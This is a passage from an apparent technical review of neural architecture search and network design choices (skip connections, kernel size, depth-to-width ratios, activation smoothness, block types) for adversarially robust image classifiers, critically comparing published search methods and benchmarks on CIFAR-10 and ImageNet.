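Both training-free scores favor cells with little pooling, which agrees with the measured results. Feng and colleagues' top 100 cells mostly contain operations with weights and have little pooling. *TRNAS* reports that its R-Score tends to select convolutions over pooling layers, and separable convolutions over dilated ones.

Feng and colleagues also count how often each operation appears in a normal cell. For every kind of convolution, the number of top cells rises and then falls as the number of copies increases, which they take as a sign that all four kinds contribute to robustness. But random cells would show much the same pattern. A DARTS cell has eight operations, and if each is chosen at random from seven kinds, 29% of cells contain no copies of a given kind, 39% contain one and 23% contain two. It would be useful to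 compare the top 100 cells with the other 900.

*TRNAS* attributes the preference for separable convolutions to their efficiency and ability to generalise, but tests neither explanation. Efficiency is a doubtful explanation, because a separable convolution in this search space has twice as many weights as a dilated one of the same kernel size and needs about twice the computation.

### Skip connections

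Most of Feng and colleagues' top 100 cells have no skip connections, while only 29% of random cells would be expected to have none. The score therefore clearly favours cells without skip connections. Feng and colleagues think this is probably a mistake, because networks without skip connections can be hard to train.

Pooling operations follow a similar curve in the same data, but in their case Feng and colleagues conclude that pooling has little effect on robustness. Interpreting one curve as an error of the score and the other as a property of robust networks requires independent evidence, which the networks of Mok and colleagues provide for pooling.

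The formula may explain the preference. One of its two factors penalises outputs that react strongly to changes in the weights, and skip connections should strengthen that reaction by letting more of the gradient through. If so, the score penalises skip connections for the property that makes networks easier to train. Feng and colleagues do not test this, but they could by adding skip connections to a fixed set of cells and recording how each factor changes.

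Robustness measurements mostly favour architectures with some skip connections. Skip connections appear on edge 4 of the best cells in NAS-RobBench-201 and make up 30% of the operations in the AdvRush architectures. Guo and colleagues' classifier also gives them mostly positive weights, but only after brief fine-tuning.

ARNAS, the method of Ou and colleagues, is a partial exception. Its search repeatedly chose cells without skip connections for the last third of the network, and its final network reached 55.87% under PGD-20. The earlier cells contained a few skip connections. Every cell in this layout also receives the outputs of both preceding cells, which gives the network some shorter paths even without skip connections. Adversarial training can therefore still work when some cells lack skip connections, but the measured results do not support removing them from every cell.

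### Kernel size

The R-Score favours smaller kernels, while the score of Feng and colleagues favours 5×5 dilated, 3×3 separable and 5×5 separable convolutions over 3×3 dilated ones. Both scores favour the 3×3 separable convolution and neither favours the 3×3 dilated one, so they differ mainly on the 5×5 operations.

Feng and colleagues' score may reflect the number of weights, since the 3×3 dilated convolution, which ranks lowest of the four convolutions, has the fewest. *TRNAS* explains the opposite preference by saying that smaller kernels make a network less sensitive to small perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument gives this some support. A 5×5 filter adds up 25 values per channel and a 3×3 filter adds up nine, so the same shift in every value can change the 5×5 filter's output 2.8 times as much if the weights have the same average size. But training can give a larger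 filter smaller weights, and *TRNAS* does not compare trained networks that differ only in kernel size.

The measured results do not settle the dispute. In NAS-RobBench-201 the best cells use 3×3 convolutions far more often than 1×1 convolutions, but the search space has no 5×5 convolution. RobNet's space has only the 3×3 separable convolution. A direct test would be to take a set of DARTS cells, change every 5×5 kernel to 3×3, and train both versions adversarially. Changing the kernels also removes weights, so the 3×3 version would need a few more channels for a fair comparison.

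### Different operations near the input and the output

Ou and colleagues looked for differences between parts of the network, whereas all of the patterns above rest on the assumption that one design suits the whole network. They ran the ARNAS search four times with different random seeds and kept the top ten architectures from each run. In the first two stages, the cells mostly used separable convolutions, with a few dilated convolutions and skip connections. In the last stage, they mostly used dilated convolutions, with a few separable ones.

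Ou and colleagues explain this by the number of weights. They argue that more weights improve clean accuracy, while fewer make it harder for a perturbation to change the output. In the DARTS space, dilated convolutions have fewer weights than separable ones of the same kernel size because the network applies them once instead of twice. Ou and colleagues describe a dilated convolution as one that fixes some of its weights at zero. A 3×3 dilated filter is like a 5×5 filter with 16 of its 25 weights fixed at zero, but it has the same nine weights to learn as an ordinary 3×3 filter.

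The claim that fewer weights improve robustness also conflicts with most measured results. RobNet cells became more robust as the number of convolutions rose, and Jung and colleagues found that NAS-Bench-201 cells with more weights were generally more robust after standard training. Among the architectures Mok and colleagues compared, those with many dilated convolutions were less robust than those with many separable ones. That comparison used the same normal cell throughout the network, so dilated convolutions could still be better in the last stage alone.

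The comparison of ARNAS layouts does not test that possibility, because each layout had its own search. Ou and colleagues did not replace the dilated convolutions in the last stage of a finished network with separable ones and retrain it. The 40 architectures are also weaker evidence than 40 independently searched and trained networks would be, because they come from only four searches and were selected by their losses in a supernet instead of by robust accuracy after separate training. A supernet may favour dilated convolutions in the last stage only because they have fewer weights to train in a short search.

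## Depth, width, activation functions and blocks

Most of the searches above design only a cell. A human designer sets the rest of the network, including the number of blocks and channels, the activation function and the first few layers. Researchers have mostly studied these choices with sweeps, training many networks under attack and comparing the results. A sweep measures robust accuracy directly, so it needs no proxy, but it can cover only a few choices at a time.

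A residual network has a stem that processes the raw image, then several stages, then a classifier. Each stage is a series of blocks that work on feature maps of one size, and the maps' height and width usually halve from one stage to the next. In this section, depth means the number of blocks and width means the number of channels.

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of each stage. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) ran a larger sweep that also covered block design. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used ImageNet instead, and the same group reduced its findings to three rules in *Robust Principles* (2023).

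| Sweep | Networks | Images | Training during the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Wang and colleagues | 125 depth settings, then selected widths | CIFAR-10 | PGD-10, 100 epochs |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | More than 1,200, including 343 depth and 512 width settings | Mainly CIFAR-10 | TRADES with PGD-10, 100 epochs |
| *RobArch* | More than 150 | ImageNet | FGSM, 15 epochs |
| *Robust Principles* | Random settings with three to six stages | ImageNet | FGSM |

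### Dividing capacity between stages

Huang, Wang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers and three stages of five blocks each. Its width factor of 10 gives the stages 160, 320 and 640 channels, ten times as many as in the narrowest version. They tested all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage with PGD-20 at 8/255.

Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and networks with about 20 million differed in robustness by up to six points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half as many parameters as WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

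Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. Lowering its width factor from 10 to 4 raised PGD-20 accuracy from about 52% to 55% and reduced the network to 17 million parameters. Combining the best depths with the best widths brought no further gain. The resulting rule sets the stages' width factors in the ratio 10:10:4. For WRN-34 this means 160, 320 and 256 channels, a ratio of 1:2:1.6. This is close to the 1:2:2 layout that accounted for most of ARNAS's advantage.

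To compare networks of similar size, Huang, Wang and colleagues doubled all three factors, which produced WRN-34-R, with 68.1 million parameters, and compared it with WRN-34-12, which has 66.5 million. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R scored 50.0% after PGD training and 53.5% after TRADES, while WRN-34-12 scored 49.2% and 51.8%. But Huang, Lu and colleagues calculated that WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion operations per image and WRN-34-12 needs 9.6 billion. As in ARNAS, the added computation comes from the extra channels in the early stages.

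The original 10:10:4 network is better evidence for the rule, because it is WRN-34-10 with channels removed. It has fewer parameters and needs less computation, but is about three points more robust. Applying the rule to a DARTS network also raised its PGD-20 accuracy from 54.2% to 55.0% while cutting its parameters from 6.6 million to 2.5 million. On ImageNet, the rule improved ResNet-50 by only 0.7 points at equal size.

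### Scaling depth and width together

Huang, Lu and colleagues found a rule for changing depth and width at the same time, something Huang, Wang and colleagues did not find. They varied the depths of the three stages (343 networks) and then the widths (512 networks). Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robustness. At any given total, however, the most robust networks had stage depths in a ratio of about 2:2:1 and width factors in a ratio of about 2:2.5:1.

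They then held the computation fixed and varied the share of depth,

$$r_D=\frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i+\sum W_i}$$

where *D<sub>i</sub>* is the number of blocks in stage *i* and *W<sub>i</sub>* its width factor. Robust accuracy rose until *r<sub>D</sub>* reached about 0.7 and fell quickly after that. This gives a depth-to-width ratio of 7:3.

As an example, take WRN-28-10, which has four blocks and a width factor of 10 in every stage. Its *r<sub>D</sub>* is 12/42, or 0.29, so by this rule it is much too wide. A replacement that needs about the same computation can be worked out as follows:

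1. Write the depths as 2*d*, 2*d* and *d*, and the width factors as 2*w*, 2.5*w* and *w*.
2. Set 5*d*/(5*d* + 5.5*w*) = 0.7, which gives *d* ≈ 2.57*w*.
3. Try *d* = 7. The depths are 14, 14 and 7. With *w* = 2.73, the width factors are 5.5, 6.8 and 2.7, which round to 5, 7 and 3.
4. Check the computation, and choose another *d* if it is too high or too low.

For step 4, a block with two 3×3 convolutions and *C* channels has about 18*C*² weights and performs 18*C*² multiplications at every position in the feature map.

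| Stage | Positions | WRN-28-10 | Multiplications (billions) | Scaled network | Multiplications (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 4 blocks, 160 channels | 1.89 | 14 blocks, 80 channels | 1.65 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 blocks, 320 channels | 1.89 | 14 blocks, 224 channels | 3.24 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 blocks, 640 channels | 1.89 | 7 blocks, 192 channels | 0.30 |
| Total | | 38.7 million weights | 5.66 | 18.9 million weights | 5.19 |

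The scaled network has half as many parameters and needs slightly less computation. Huang, Lu and colleagues use these settings for their smallest network, WRN-A1, and report that it is more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters and needs eight times the computation.

The 7:3 ratio applies only to this family of networks because it compares the number of blocks with a multiplier on base widths of 16, 32 or 64 channels. A family with other base widths would have a different best ratio.

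### A width-to-depth ratio for ImageNet

*RobArch* keeps every network near the 26 million parameters of ResNet-50, which has four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Among 36 arrangements of depth, the best had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks, which again favors a short last stage. This arrangement raised accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 from 30.4% to 33.3%. Networks with three or four stages did about equally well, and those with five or six did worse.

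As Peng and colleagues kept making the network deeper and narrower, robustness improved until training collapsed through catastrophic overfitting. They recommend deepening the network until just before that point. Because they trained with FGSM during the sweep, the limit may depend on the training method as much as on the architecture, and PGD training might work with deeper networks.

*Robust Principles* turns the trade-off into an average width-to-depth ratio for a network with *n* stages:

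$$\rho=\frac{W_1/D_1+W_2/D_2+\dots+W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here *W<sub>i</sub>* is the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions, and the formula leaves out the last stage. For ResNet-50 the ratio is (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32. The best tenth of the sampled networks at every attack budget had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Peng and colleagues chose depths of 5, 8, 13 and 1 and widths of 36, 72, 140 and 270, which give a ratio of 9.0. Their network gained 3.3 points over ResNet-50. With ResNet-50's usual blocks, these widths would give fewer than 10 million parameters instead of the reported 25.8 million, so the blocks must differ in some other way.

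The range is a rough guide. The best arrangement of depths in *RobArch* kept ResNet-50's widths, for a ratio of 16.2, and still gained 2.9 points. WRN-A1, from an independent sweep on CIFAR-10, has a ratio of 10.9, which is inside the range. WRN-34-R is an exception because it is more robust than WRN-34-12 despite its higher ratio (96 compared with 58). Reducing the last stage and making the earlier stages deep and narrow are therefore separate ways to improve a network.

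### Where theory and the sweeps disagree

Huang, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights:

$$\Lambda\;\le\;\prod_{j}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

Here *h<sub>j</sub>* is the width of layer *j* and σ<sub>*j*</sub> is the standard deviation of its weights. Wider layers make each factor larger, and extra layers add factors, so both appear to make a network more sensitive to perturbations. Boxi Wu and colleagues also linked width to instability in a 2021 analysis. But Zhenyu Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that width helps in very large networks and that depth helps only with certain initial weights.

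In the sweeps, deep, narrow networks do best at a fixed budget, and enlarging a well-proportioned network makes it more robust. Both results contradict the simplest reading of the bound. When Huang, Wang and colleagues scaled the 10:10:4 design from 1.1 to 68 million parameters, PGD-20 accuracy rose from 50.9% to 55.4%, although most of the gain came by 4.3 million parameters.

Part of the conflict comes from assuming that σ stays fixed as width grows. If a layer's width increases from 100 to 400 with σ at 0.1, its factor doubles from 2 to 4. But standard initialisation shrinks σ in proportion to 1/√*h*, so σ would fall to 0.05 in the wider layer and the factor would stay at 2. After training, the weights are no longer random, and weight decay also affects their size.

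The bound also describes what happens when only depth or width increases, while the sweeps show which of the two makes better use of a fixed budget. A low Lipschitz constant is not enough for robustness, because the network must also classify images correctly. As networks grew in the scaling experiment, clean accuracy rose from 80.6% to 88.1%, and robust accuracy rose roughly in proportion, staying between 63% and 64% of clean accuracy.

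Measurements on trained networks support a weaker form of the theory. Shrinking the last stage made the whole network less sensitive, whereas narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive but not the whole network. Huang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

### Learning the width of each layer

*Neural architecture search for adversarial robustness via learnable pruning* (2024) lets training choose the widths. Its method, ANAS-P, starts with a network that has had 100 epochs of adversarial training and gives every channel a mask value between 0 and 1. The network uses a channel only if its value is above 0.5. That cut-off has no useful gradient, so the method passes the gradient through as if the cut-off were not there. For 20 epochs it trains weights and masks together on the loss

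$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\gamma\,\big|\text{MACs}-T\big|^2$$

where MACs is the number of multiply-accumulate operations and *T* the target. A channel that the mask has switched off keeps its weights and can return later. The remaining network then trains for another 40 epochs.

ANAS-P found widths that removed 99% of the convolution computation in VGG-16, an older design without skip connections. On CIFAR-10 the pruned network lost 0.75 points of clean accuracy and 4.58 points under AutoAttack, while two earlier pruning methods lost more than 18 points under AutoAttack. ANAS-P can cut some layers more than others. Cutting every layer equally would leave about a tenth of the channels, or 6 of 64 in the first layers and 51 of 512 in the last, because computation depends on the product of input and output channels.

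The result is a set of widths for one network, not a general rule. The computation penalty also works against the 10:10:4 rule, because removing a channel near the input, where feature maps are large, saves more computation than removing one near the output. The pruned network also keeps its trained weights, so its accuracy depends on those weights as well as the widths.

### Residual blocks

The usual block in a wide residual network, the basic block, has two 3×3 convolutions. A bottleneck block has a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution, and another 1×1 convolution that restores it. Huang, Lu and colleagues improved the bottleneck in steps, at about 265 million parameters and 39 billion operations throughout:

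| Block | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.5% | 56.8% |
| Bottleneck | 85.5% | 57.5% |
| + parallel groups of channels | 85.5% | 57.5% |
| + groups that feed into one another | 86.3% | 59.5% |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 86.6% | 60.5% |

The largest gain came from splitting the 3×3 convolution into groups and passing each group's output to the next, so the signal goes through more convolutions within one block. Applying the activation function before each convolution instead of after it also worked better in the sweep, especially in basic blocks.

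Combining this block with the 7:3 rule gives the RobustResNets. The smallest, A1, scored 54.4% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.7% for WRN-28-10, which needs about the same computation and has nearly twice the parameters. The largest, A4, scored 56.3%, compared with 52.8% for WRN-70-16. A4 needs almost eight times the computation of A1 to gain 1.9 points, so good proportions improve robustness with much less added computation than a larger network does.

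#### Disagreements over squeeze-and-excitation and kernel size

A squeeze-and-excitation module averages each channel over the image, feeds the averages through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting number between 0 and 1. The reduction ratio *r* sets how small the inner layer is. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard module with *r* = 16 lowered PGD-20 accuracy from 57.5% to 56.9%. With a skip connection around it, the module raised accuracy slightly instead. On ImageNet, *Robust Principles* reports that the standard module with *r* = 4 raised accuracy by 2.1 points.

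Peng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to *r*. In their sweep on a wide residual network, robustness fell as *r* grew, but it dropped below that of the network without the module only when *r* was above 32. This does not explain why Huang, Lu and colleagues saw a loss at 16. The effect on CIFAR-10 is small enough that other differences between the two setups could determine whether it is a gain or a loss.

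The best kernel size seems to depend on image size. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained networks with all 64 combinations of 3×3 to 9×9 kernels in three stages and found no general benefit from larger kernels. Larger kernels began to help when the researchers enlarged the images to 128 × 128 pixels. In *RobArch*, 7×7 kernels raised accuracy on ImageNet by 4.2 points, more than any other single change in its comparison. Dilated convolutions lowered it by 2.1 to 2.5 points, further evidence against using them throughout a network.

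### The stem and the combined ImageNet design

ResNet-50's stem quarters the height and width of the image with a convolution and a pooling layer. Vision transformers usually cut the image into separate patches instead. *Robust Principles* compares these stems under PGD-10 at 4/255:

- ResNet-50's own stem gave 30.6%.
- A patch stem with separate 4×4 patches gave 31.7%.
- Overlapping patches, taken at every pixel, gave 33.2%.
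- Replacing the pooling with a later reduction in the first stage gave 33.1%.

Overlap and gentler downsampling both helped. They also make some layers process larger feature maps, so the gain at equal parameter count again comes with some extra computation.

Peng and colleagues then applied their rules to ResNet-50 one after another and trained each version three times:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
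|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| + new depths and widths | 25.8 | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| + new stem with 96 channels | 25.9 | 58.0% | 34.9% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation, *r* = 4 | 26.2 | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| + SiLU activation | 26.2 | 62.0% | 39.7% |

The gains partly overlap. Later reduction in the stem added 2.5 points by itself, but the whole new stem added only 1.0 point here. *RobArch* also describes three changes to width that each helped alone but together did worse than any one of them.

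The total gain holds under stronger training and testing. After PGD-based training, ResNet-50 scored 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the redesigned network scored 44.1%. On CIFAR-10, the gain depends on the training method. The redesigned WRN-28-10 gained 3.5 points under AutoAttack after PGD training but only 0.3 after TRADES. With TRADES it reached 52.1%, which is 2.3 points below RobustResNet-A1, so design rules from ImageNet are not the best choice for small images.

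### Smooth activation functions

The standard activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Smooth alternatives such as SiLU, which is *x*/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), and GELU change slope gradually.

Adversarial training uses gradients both to build the attack and to update the weights. When a small change to the image pushes many ReLUs across zero, the gradient changes abruptly, and the direction computed at one point may be wrong a short distance away. With a smooth activation function, the gradient stays useful over a larger distance, so the attack finds harder examples for the network to learn from in the same number of steps. Smoothness also brings the network closer to meeting the conditions of Danskin's theorem.

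In *Robust Principles*, replacing ReLU with SiLU raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 30.6% to 34.1%, and GELU raised it to 33.1%. A ReLU with a learnable slope for negative inputs, which keeps the sharp corner, scored 30.4%. This suggests that smoothness improves robustness but extra flexibility does not. However, these networks were trained with FGSM, whose single step relies most on a predictable gradient, so the gains may be smaller with PGD training.

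Results for smooth activation functions are weaker on smaller images. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared ReLU with three smooth functions on three datasets. After 100 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, ReLU usually did as well or better. SiLU outperformed ReLU on CIFAR-10 only with a stronger training recipe that used 400 epochs and weight averaging. The smooth functions also needed the right weight decay.

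#### How sharp the curve should be

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, published in March 2026, treat smoothness as a matter of degree. One of their three families of functions generalises SiLU:

$$f_\alpha(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

The second derivative of parametric SiLU, x·sigmoid(αx), is largest at zero, where it equals α/2. The maximum is 0.5 for ordinary SiLU (α = 1) and about 0.8 for GELU. As α grows, the curve approaches ReLU, whose second derivative is effectively infinite at zero.

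Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α from 1 to 50 in each family and tested it with AutoAttack. The three curves nearly coincided when plotted against the maximum second derivative below 15, and all peaked between 4 and 10. The peaks stayed in this range with two other training methods, a wider network and CIFAR-100. An α of 12 gives a maximum second derivative in the middle of this range. The function then switches from mostly blocking to mostly passing its input between about −0.2 and 0.2, while SiLU does so between −2.2 and 2.2. The best functions in this study are therefore much closer to ReLU than SiLU is, but still smooth.

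They argue that a function with too little curvature is almost linear, which limits what the network can learn. Too much curvature makes the loss change sharply as the weights change, and earlier work associates sharp minima with poor results on new images. They show that the activation's second derivative appears in the diagonal of the Hessian with respect to the weights, and they found that the diagonal entries were smallest when the curvature was between 4 and 10. The formula explains the larger entries above 10 more easily than those below 4, where a smaller second derivative should contribute less.

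The range may also depend on normalisation. Most of these networks multiply each channel by a learned scale *c* just before the activation. SiLU applied to *cx* equals *c* times *f<sub>α</sub>*(*x*) with α = *c*, so a network can sharpen SiLU by learning a larger scale. Weight decay shrinks *c*, which flattens the function. That could be why Huang, Lu and colleagues found it crucial to exempt these scales from weight decay when using smooth functions. Recording *c* during training would test this conjecture.

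Yu and colleagues trained each setting once, so the broad peak is more reliable than the position of any one maximum. The ImageNet results do not fit the recommended range perfectly, because GELU is closer to it than SiLU but did one point worse.

### Convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks

Vision transformers use attention to let every patch of an image use information from the others. Hybrids combine transformers with convolutional networks, for example by putting a convolutional stem in front of a transformer. *RobArch* cites a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues in which a transformer and a ResNet with GELU were about equally robust when their sizes matched, although transformers had a reputation for being more robust.

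*RobArch* reports that each of its convolutional networks beats the XCiT transformer of similar size under AutoAttack on ImageNet. Its 26-million-parameter network is 9.2 points more robust than ResNet-50. The XCiT results come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard where each team uses its own training recipe, so the comparison shows that convolutional networks can compete with transformers, but not that convolution is better than attention.

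Experiments on individual parts suggest that only some transformer features improve robustness. A smooth activation and large kernels, which let a convolution cover a wider area, both made ResNet-50 more robust. Patch stems helped less than overlapping convolutions, which favours hybrids with a convolutional stem, although Peng and colleagues tested the stems only in a convolutional network. Two other transformer features made networks less robust: using one activation per block instead of three, which lowered accuracy from 30.4% to 24.8%, and inverted bottlenecks, which widen the middle of a block instead of narrowing it.

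The most recent overview, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), covers 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models published between 2019 and 2024, including convolutional networks and transformers with convolutional stems. The models averaged 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The largest redesigned network in *Robust Principles*, with 104 million parameters, reached 73.4% and 48.9%, only slightly above those averages.

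Robustness came with a loss of accuracy on clean images, averaging 8.5 points across the 30 models compared with the same architectures after standard training. The ten most robust models averaged only 77.9% clean accuracy. These averages pool all the families and mix models of different sizes and training recipes, so they do not show whether convolution, attention or a mixture is best. Testing that would require comparing networks of all three kinds with the same training recipe, number of parameters and amount of computation.

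## Whether searched networks beat simpler alternatives

A search is worth running only if its network is more robust than one that takes less effort to get. A designer could instead pick the best of several random candidates, reuse a network from a search for clean accuracy, train an ordinary network such as ResNet-18 with equal care, or train a larger network on more data.

### Search algorithms on NAS-RobBench-201

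NAS-RobBench-201 allows the fairest comparison between search algorithms because all of its cells received the same adversarial training. Wu and colleagues ran three algorithms 100 times each on its CIFAR-10 results. Each run made 150 queries, each looking up the accuracy of one cell.

Random search draws cells at random and keeps the best. Local search starts from a random cell, scores every cell that differs from it in one operation, moves to the best of them, and repeats until no change helps. A cell has six edges, and each edge can switch to four other operations, so a cell has 24 such neighbours. A budget of 150 queries therefore covers about six steps. Regularized evolution mutates good members of a population and always removes the oldest.

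The table gives the average PGD accuracy at 8/255 of the cells they found. The best cell in the space has 48.2%.

| Algorithm | Guided by clean accuracy | Guided by FGSM accuracy | Guided by PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | 47.8% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Regularized evolution | 47.6% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Random search | 47.0% | 47.1% | 47.1% |

Local search guided by PGD accuracy beats random search by 1.0 point and almost always ends near the best cell. Guiding the search by PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy, both measured after adversarial training, raises PGD accuracy by 0.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points.

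Random search does well because the space has many good cells. If a run draws 150 different cells out of 6,466, the best ranks about 43rd on average (6,467/151). About 40 cells must therefore lie within roughly a percentage point of the best one, so a better algorithm could gain little. Picking a single cell at random would be much riskier, since FGSM accuracy across the space ranges from about 40% to 70%.

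*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, attributes the success of random search to low effective dimensionality, meaning that only a few of the choices affect performance much. If only three of the six edges mattered, there would be 125 combinations of their operations, and 150 random cells would have a 70% chance of including the best one, compared with 1% if all six mattered. The survey is arguing mainly against grid search, which tests a fixed set of combinations, so its argument does not rule out local search doing better here.

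Gradient-based searches did far worse than random search on the same cells. DARTS found a cell with 21.3% PGD accuracy, and AdvRush found one with 33.0%. Both cells classify poorly even without an attack, with clean accuracies of 33.2% and 58.7%. A likely cause is the drift towards skip connections that affects DARTS. AdvRush beat DARTS by 11.7 points but was 14 points worse than random search, so a study that compared it only with DARTS would have made it look very successful.

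### Searches for clean accuracy in the DARTS space

Nobody has trained every cell in the DARTS space, so comparisons there rely on a few finished networks. Feng and colleagues compiled the accuracies below for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255. The last row is the network they found using their own score, ZCPRob.

| Network | Designed for | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
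|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, by hand | 11.2 | 84.09% | 43.22% |
| DenseNet-121 | Clean accuracy, by hand | 7.0 | 85.95% | 47.46% |
| DARTS | Clean accuracy, by search | 3.3 | 85.17% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | Clean accuracy, by search | 3.4 | 85.37% | 48.52% |
| WsrNAS | Robustness | 3.0 | 83.94% | 43.91% |
| DSRNA | Robustness | 2.0 | 80.93% | 44.87% |
| CRoZe | Robustness | 5.5 | 84.28% | 48.14% |
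| RobNet-free | Robustness | 5.6 | 85.00% | 48.56% |
| RACL | Robustness | 3.6 | 83.97% | 48.59% |
| ZCPRob | Robustness | 3.4 | 85.60% | 49.97% |

The ZCPRob network is 6.75 points more robust than ResNet-18. P-DARTS, whose search had no robustness term, is 5.30 points ahead of ResNet-18, so at most 1.45 points of the gain can come from searching for robustness. RobNet-free and RACL lead P-DARTS by 0.04 and 0.07 points, or four and seven images out of 10,000. The other three robustness-aware searches produced networks less robust than P-DARTS.

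Results on larger problems are similar. On CIFAR-100, a network chosen by the size of its loss gradient, a training-free score for clean accuracy, reached 25.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. DSRNA reached 25.20%, and RACL, CRoZe and WsrNAS were all below 23%. On ImageNet, the network chosen by synflow, another such score, reached 9.42%, higher than any of those four. The ZCPRob network had the highest accuracy on both datasets, with 29.95% on CIFAR-100 and 10.38% on ImageNet.

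Feng and colleagues also changed the goal of a search more directly, by replacing the reward in the reinforcement-learning search that had produced NASNet. The original reward was accuracy after training, and they used ZCPRob instead. The resulting network reached 53.23% PGD-20 accuracy, compared with 50.25% for NASNet. This is the largest gain from scoring robustness in their paper, but clean accuracy also rose by 6.7 points, so NASNet, which P-DARTS beats on both measures, was a weak network to start from.

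None of these comparisons includes random cells from the DARTS space, although Feng and colleagues have the data to add them. They could repeatedly draw ten of the 223 adversarially trained networks in Tiny-RobustBench at random and record the accuracy of the best network in each draw.

### Reused results and single runs

The figures in such tables often come from several papers. Feng and colleagues mark the CRoZe row in their table as copied from Ha and colleagues, but other rows appear to be copied too. The table lists PGD-20 accuracies of 50.45% for DARTS and 51.32% for P-DARTS, which match the figures Mok and colleagues measured in 2021. Two separate training runs would hardly ever classify exactly the same number of the 10,000 test images correctly. Both figures also appear in the comparison by Ou and colleagues.

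Reusing baseline results from earlier papers saves computation and is reasonable if the training settings match. Feng and colleagues say their settings follow those of Mok and colleagues. But several papers then compare their methods with a single training run of each baseline, and if that run was unlucky, every later method looks better than it is.

The table omits AdvRush, although Feng and colleagues compare their ZCPRob network with it elsewhere. Under AutoAttack, Mok and colleagues reported 50.04% accuracy for AdvRush and Ou and colleagues reported 49.28%, compared with 49.97% for the ZCPRob network. When Feng and colleagues attacked each network with examples made on the other, AdvRush kept 66.12% accuracy and the ZCPRob network 64.24%. It is therefore unclear which network is more robust.

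The lead over P-DARTS is also uncertain because Feng and colleagues' main comparison uses their best architecture, which they say is the convention in this field. Their average accuracy over two searches was 0.77 points lower under PGD-20. If AutoAttack accuracy fell by the same amount, the lead would shrink from 1.45 points to about 0.7.

Reporting only the best result favours methods that are run more times. The networks found with NASWOT varied with a standard deviation of 0.89 points, so the best of five searches would be about a point above the average by chance. NAS-RobBench-201 trains each cell three times and averages its search results over 100 runs, so its one-point gap between local and random search is much more reliable than a one-point gap between two DARTS networks.

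### Training recipes

Training settings can change a network's robust accuracy by more than a search does. Feng and colleagues report a PGD-20 accuracy of 45.86% for ResNet-18, while Liu and colleagues reached 51.9% with the same architecture, attack and budget. The ZCPRob network reached 52.75%, which is 6.9 points above the first ResNet-18 result but less than a point above the second.

A single training setting can have a large effect on robustness. With the higher weight decay that Mok and colleagues tried, even the ordinary DARTS network beats the ZCPRob network under PGD-20. A better training recipe might help the ZCPRob network just as much, so this does not prove that the search was useless. But a lead over a baseline is convincing only if the training of both networks has been tuned.

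When training stops also affects the comparison. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks soon after the learning rate first drops, then declines while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Comparing one network at its peak with another after its decline would favour the first, whatever their architectures. Training every network for the same number of epochs does not fully solve this, because a network with 11 million parameters may overfit sooner than one with 3 million. Feng and colleagues lower the learning rate at epoch 100, but their settings for the main comparison include no stopping rule. Reporting each network's best and final robust accuracy would show how much of the gap between networks comes from overfitting.

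### Robustness from architecture alone

Devaguptapu and colleagues tested whether architecture alone can make a network robust by giving hand-designed and searched networks standard training on four image datasets. They attacked the networks with FGSM, FGSM from a random starting point, PGD-10 with steps of 2/255, and APGD with ten random restarts, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

They also tested whether the vulnerability of DARTS networks comes from the search space or from the search. For this they trained networks built from randomly sampled DARTS cells, and ensembles of three smaller random networks with 20 cells in total, such as 12, 6 and 2. A small additional network, trained for two epochs, combined the three outputs. The attacks treated the ensemble as a single network. On CIFAR-10, the averages over four runs compare with single networks as follows:

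| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 97.03% | 7.09% | 6.10% |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05% | 9.84% | 8.36% |
| Random cells | 95.57% | 14.47% | 12.56% |
| Ensemble of random cells | 93.77% | 21.68% | 20.78% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.48% | 24.27% | 23.13% |

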